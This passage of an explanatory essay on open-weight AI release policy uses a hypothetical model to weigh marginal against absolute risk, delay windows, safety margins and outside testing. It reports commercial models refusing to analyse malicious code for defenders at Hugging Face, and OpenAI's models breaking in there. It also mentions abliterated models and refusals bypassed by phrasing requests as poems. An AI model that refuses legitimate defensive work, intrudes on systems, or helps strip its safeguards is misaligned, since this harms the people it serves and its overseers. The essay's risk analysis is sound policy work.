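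If people can already download a model as good as Tern, the extra harm from a dangerous capability in Tern might be 30 instead of 300. Even at a 5% chance of danger, publishing now would then be worth 8.5 and waiting about 7.4. But the developer also has to count the substitute's effect on the benefits, because users who can already get a similar model gain less from Tern. If the benefits also fell by nine tenths, to 1 now and 0.8 later, waiting would again be better, at about 0.5 against −0.5. Tern may still offer some benefits that the substitute doesn't, such as lower prices or better support for a small language.

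Unplanned capabilities make it harder to judge whether one model can substitute for another. Two coding models with the same scores on familiar tests may differ greatly in their skill with industrial controllers if only one was trained on the manuals, and evaluators can't compare them on that skill until it has been tested.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss danger that builds up over many releases. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous skill, and experts agree that 60 is dangerous. If ten developers then release models in turn, each scoring three points above the last, every release adds only a small marginal risk, but the seventh model scores 61.

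| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Gain over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 55 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 58 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 61 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 64 | 3 | 24 |
| 9 | 67 | 3 | 27 |
| 10 | 70 | 3 | 30 |

All ten developers can truthfully report a small marginal risk. Some tests in the gpt-oss study had margins of error of several points, so a developer might even describe a three-point gain as no measurable change. But the seventh release is dangerous, and by the tenth the public has a model 30 points stronger than the one it had at the start.

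In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level without any clear jump, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could not meaningfully intervene after publishing the model. That makes sense for a single release, but over a series, the same lack of control lets small increases in risk accumulate, since nobody can take back the earlier models.

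The seventh developer can fairly reply that withholding the model would achieve little, because one with a score of 58 would still be in circulation. A limit on absolute risk works only if several developers keep to it and it stays fixed as models improve. DeepSeek's policy combines the two approaches, with tiers that depend on other companies' models and red lines meant to cap the total danger. Petropoulos and colleagues criticise OpenAI's comparison with existing models as a moving target. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

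### Who a delay holds back

That record supports perhaps the best argument for publishing, which is that rivals will do it anyway. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that in August 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

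Commey's mathematical model examines the argument group by group. Without a release, each group has a constant chance per year, λ, of obtaining an adequate substitute by theft, by copying a hosted model's outputs, through a rival's release or in some other way. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years, and so gains something from the release, is

- e^(−λt)

Commey's starting values are a λ of 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations. Opportunists, who misuse whatever is easy to get, have almost no other route. After one year, these values give:

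| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Have one after a year without release | Still gain from the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | No other route | About 0% | About 100% |

With these values, withholding the weights hinders defenders somewhat more than the most capable attackers, but it hinders opportunists most of all. Stoica's argument therefore applies well to attackers such as state intelligence agencies, but not to opportunists such as a teenager with a grudge.

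In Commey's model, built-in refusals can still deter opportunists after an open release, because not everyone will bother to remove them. The 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face make that less plausible, since an opportunist can download a copy someone else has modified. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. An opportunist may be able to use a working exploit as it is, but would still need a laboratory to use a protocol for growing a pathogen.

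The rates are assumptions that nobody has measured for any real capability. When Commey varied 13 inputs, each of the model's four release policies came out best for some input values: hosted access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards.

For early access to work, defenders have to finish their protective work before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish and τ the length of the early-access window in years. If the finishing time follows the same kind of constant-chance rule, the probability that they finish first is

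- μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table applies this to two invented jobs, using Commey's λ of 0.95 for well-resourced attackers. Its shortest window is the one Kimi K3 had.

| Protective work | Average time needed | 11-day window | Six-month window | Weights never published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a widely used program | 6 months | 6% | 52% | 68% |
| Replacing controllers at waterworks | 5 years | 1% | 8% | 17% |

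Half a year gives the programmers a reasonable chance but hardly helps the waterworks. Withholding the weights forever would hardly help the waterworks either, because attackers would probably find a substitute long before the last controller was replaced. The calculation is also optimistic in leaving out leaks from the chosen defenders, which Meta's experience with LLaMA suggests it should include.

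The claim that rivals publish anyway is therefore a good reason to keep a delay short and use it for urgent repairs. It is a weaker reason when a model is clearly ahead of every open one, because rivals will have nothing equivalent to publish for a few months. In mid-2026, open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, so a developer at the frontier had roughly that long before rivals could publish an equivalent model.

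### Access, scrutiny and misuse of hosted models

Defenders sometimes need a model they control. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried commercial American models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, but used a Chinese open-weight model after the American ones refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that researchers working on defence can sometimes get special access to hosted models, but academics who study attacks find this much harder.

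Special access for vetted defenders would meet part of this need if companies arranged it before an emergency. The Hugging Face case also shows that a model published earlier can be good enough. The case strongly supports having capable open models available, but it is weaker evidence that each new model must be released as soon as it is finished.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration tool, told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever". If he is right, withholding a model can be irreversible too. Commey's model includes this possibility by giving hosted access its own one-time losses, for example from political capture of the company that controls an AI model. Weidmann's argument is much stronger against withholding a model permanently than against waiting a few months. However, a developer who keeps extending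 the wait has in effect chosen to withhold the model permanently, so it helps to announce in advance what evidence would end the wait.

Publishing also brings in more testers. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Outsiders' discoveries help more when someone can fix the weakness that the model could exploit. If they find that Tern can attack a pump controller, the manufacturer can repair it. But if they find that Tern can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, no manufacturer can issue a patch, and the discovery mainly makes more people aware of the capability. Outsiders need to search for capabilities of that kind before the weights are public.

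People misuse hosted models too. Users have planned mass violence and produced abusive images of children with popular chatbots, and have got past refusals by phrasing requests as poems. A fair comparison takes this misuse into account, which lowers the marginal risk of publishing an open model. But misuse of an open model is harder to notice. A person in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack. Investigators know about this because the person mentioned it, and no company had a log to check.

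### A margin for later methods

Six months of study will reveal little about methods that researchers invent three years later. For the danger from those methods, the developer is effectively choosing whether to publish at all. With the numbers used for Tern, publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 10/300, or about 3.3%. Suppose Tern scores 30% on a test with a danger threshold of 50%. The 20-point margin is wide enough if fewer than about 1 in 30 comparable skills later gained more than 20 points on the same weights.

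Nobody has the records needed to check whether a safety margin is wide enough to cover later gains in a model's skills. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 90 comparable skills, none of which had gained more than the margin, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 30 would do so. The measured gains from reasoning training and new tools are large and uneven enough that many skills would probably exceed the margin. A developer can still set a margin now, but should say which past gains it is based on and choose a wider one where there is little evidence.

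### Searching beyond the usual list

The 80% chance that study reveals a danger is an average over every danger Tern might have. Suppose, as in the earlier Bayes example, that half of the probability of danger lies in domains the developer does not test. Tests that catch 80% of dangers in the tested domains then catch only 40% overall. If the initial chance of danger is 5%, a clean result lowers it to about 3.1%. Publishing would still do more expected harm than good, so the six months of tests could not have justified a release whatever they found.

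With these numbers, the study has to catch at least 48% of all dangers for a clean result to justify release. The table shows two ways to reach that threshold. The last column gives the average value of waiting, then releasing the model if the study finds nothing.

| Tests | Dangers caught in tested domains | Probability of danger that lies in tested domains | Dangers caught overall | Average value |
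|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 40% | −1.2 |
| Perfect tests of the same domains | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Equally good tests of more domains | 80% | 90% | 72% | 3.5 |

Perfecting the familiar tests barely justifies a release, but extending ordinary tests to new domains justifies it comfortably. The 90% is a judgement, because no developer can know what share of the danger its domains cover. Developers can improve that judgement by running automated searches for new skills, recruiting early users in unusual trades, and listing jobs that use the same knowledge as the model's best subjects. For a coding model, such a list would soon have included the programmers who maintain pumps and valves.

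### Outside testers who have the weights

A developer's staff tend to share assumptions about what to test and how, so a second team with different habits can catch some of what they miss. If two teams each caught 60% of dangers independently, together they would catch 84%, which would raise the average value of waiting from about 1.8 to 5.3. Real teams' findings overlap more than this assumes, especially if the developer gives both teams the same list of domains and scaffold.

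The outside team also needs the weights, because with only an API it would tend to miss the same things as the hosted stage.

The LLaMA leak is the main argument against giving testers copies of the weights. If a developer sends Tern to 20 testing groups and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. A leak during testing would release the weights before the developer knows whether the model is dangerous. Testing on the developer's own secure computers avoids most of this risk. It costs more and limits how many people can take part, but the developer can still keep the weights private if the tests find a dangerous capability.

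### Preparing for a miss

Even at 80% detection, the tests miss one dangerous model in five, and these misses account for all 3 units of expected harm that remain in the example. A developer can reduce that harm without better tests by making a dangerous capability less damaging when people discover it. If preparation halved the damage from 300 units to 150, the average value of waiting would rise from 4.7 to 6.2.

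Some of this work starts with imagining the failure in detail. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine predictions specific enough for events to prove them wrong. Before releasing Tern, its developer could similarly assume that someone has used it to shut down a waterworks, and ask what people would wish they had done the month before.

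Much of the protection has to come from outside the company. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger security standards for power grids and other infrastructure. They also want the agencies that oversee these fields to exchange warnings with the institutes that test AI. These measures help no matter which developer publishes a dangerous model, and they also help against misuse of hosted models. They are therefore more valuable if rivals will publish anyway.

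The developer's own part takes less effort. The developer can name someone to receive reports of unexpected skills, agree with the main hosting sites on how to take down a model and its known copies, and set dates for retesting the weights with newer methods. It can also find out now whom to call at the companies that make industrial controllers, since only they could fix anything after a discovery.
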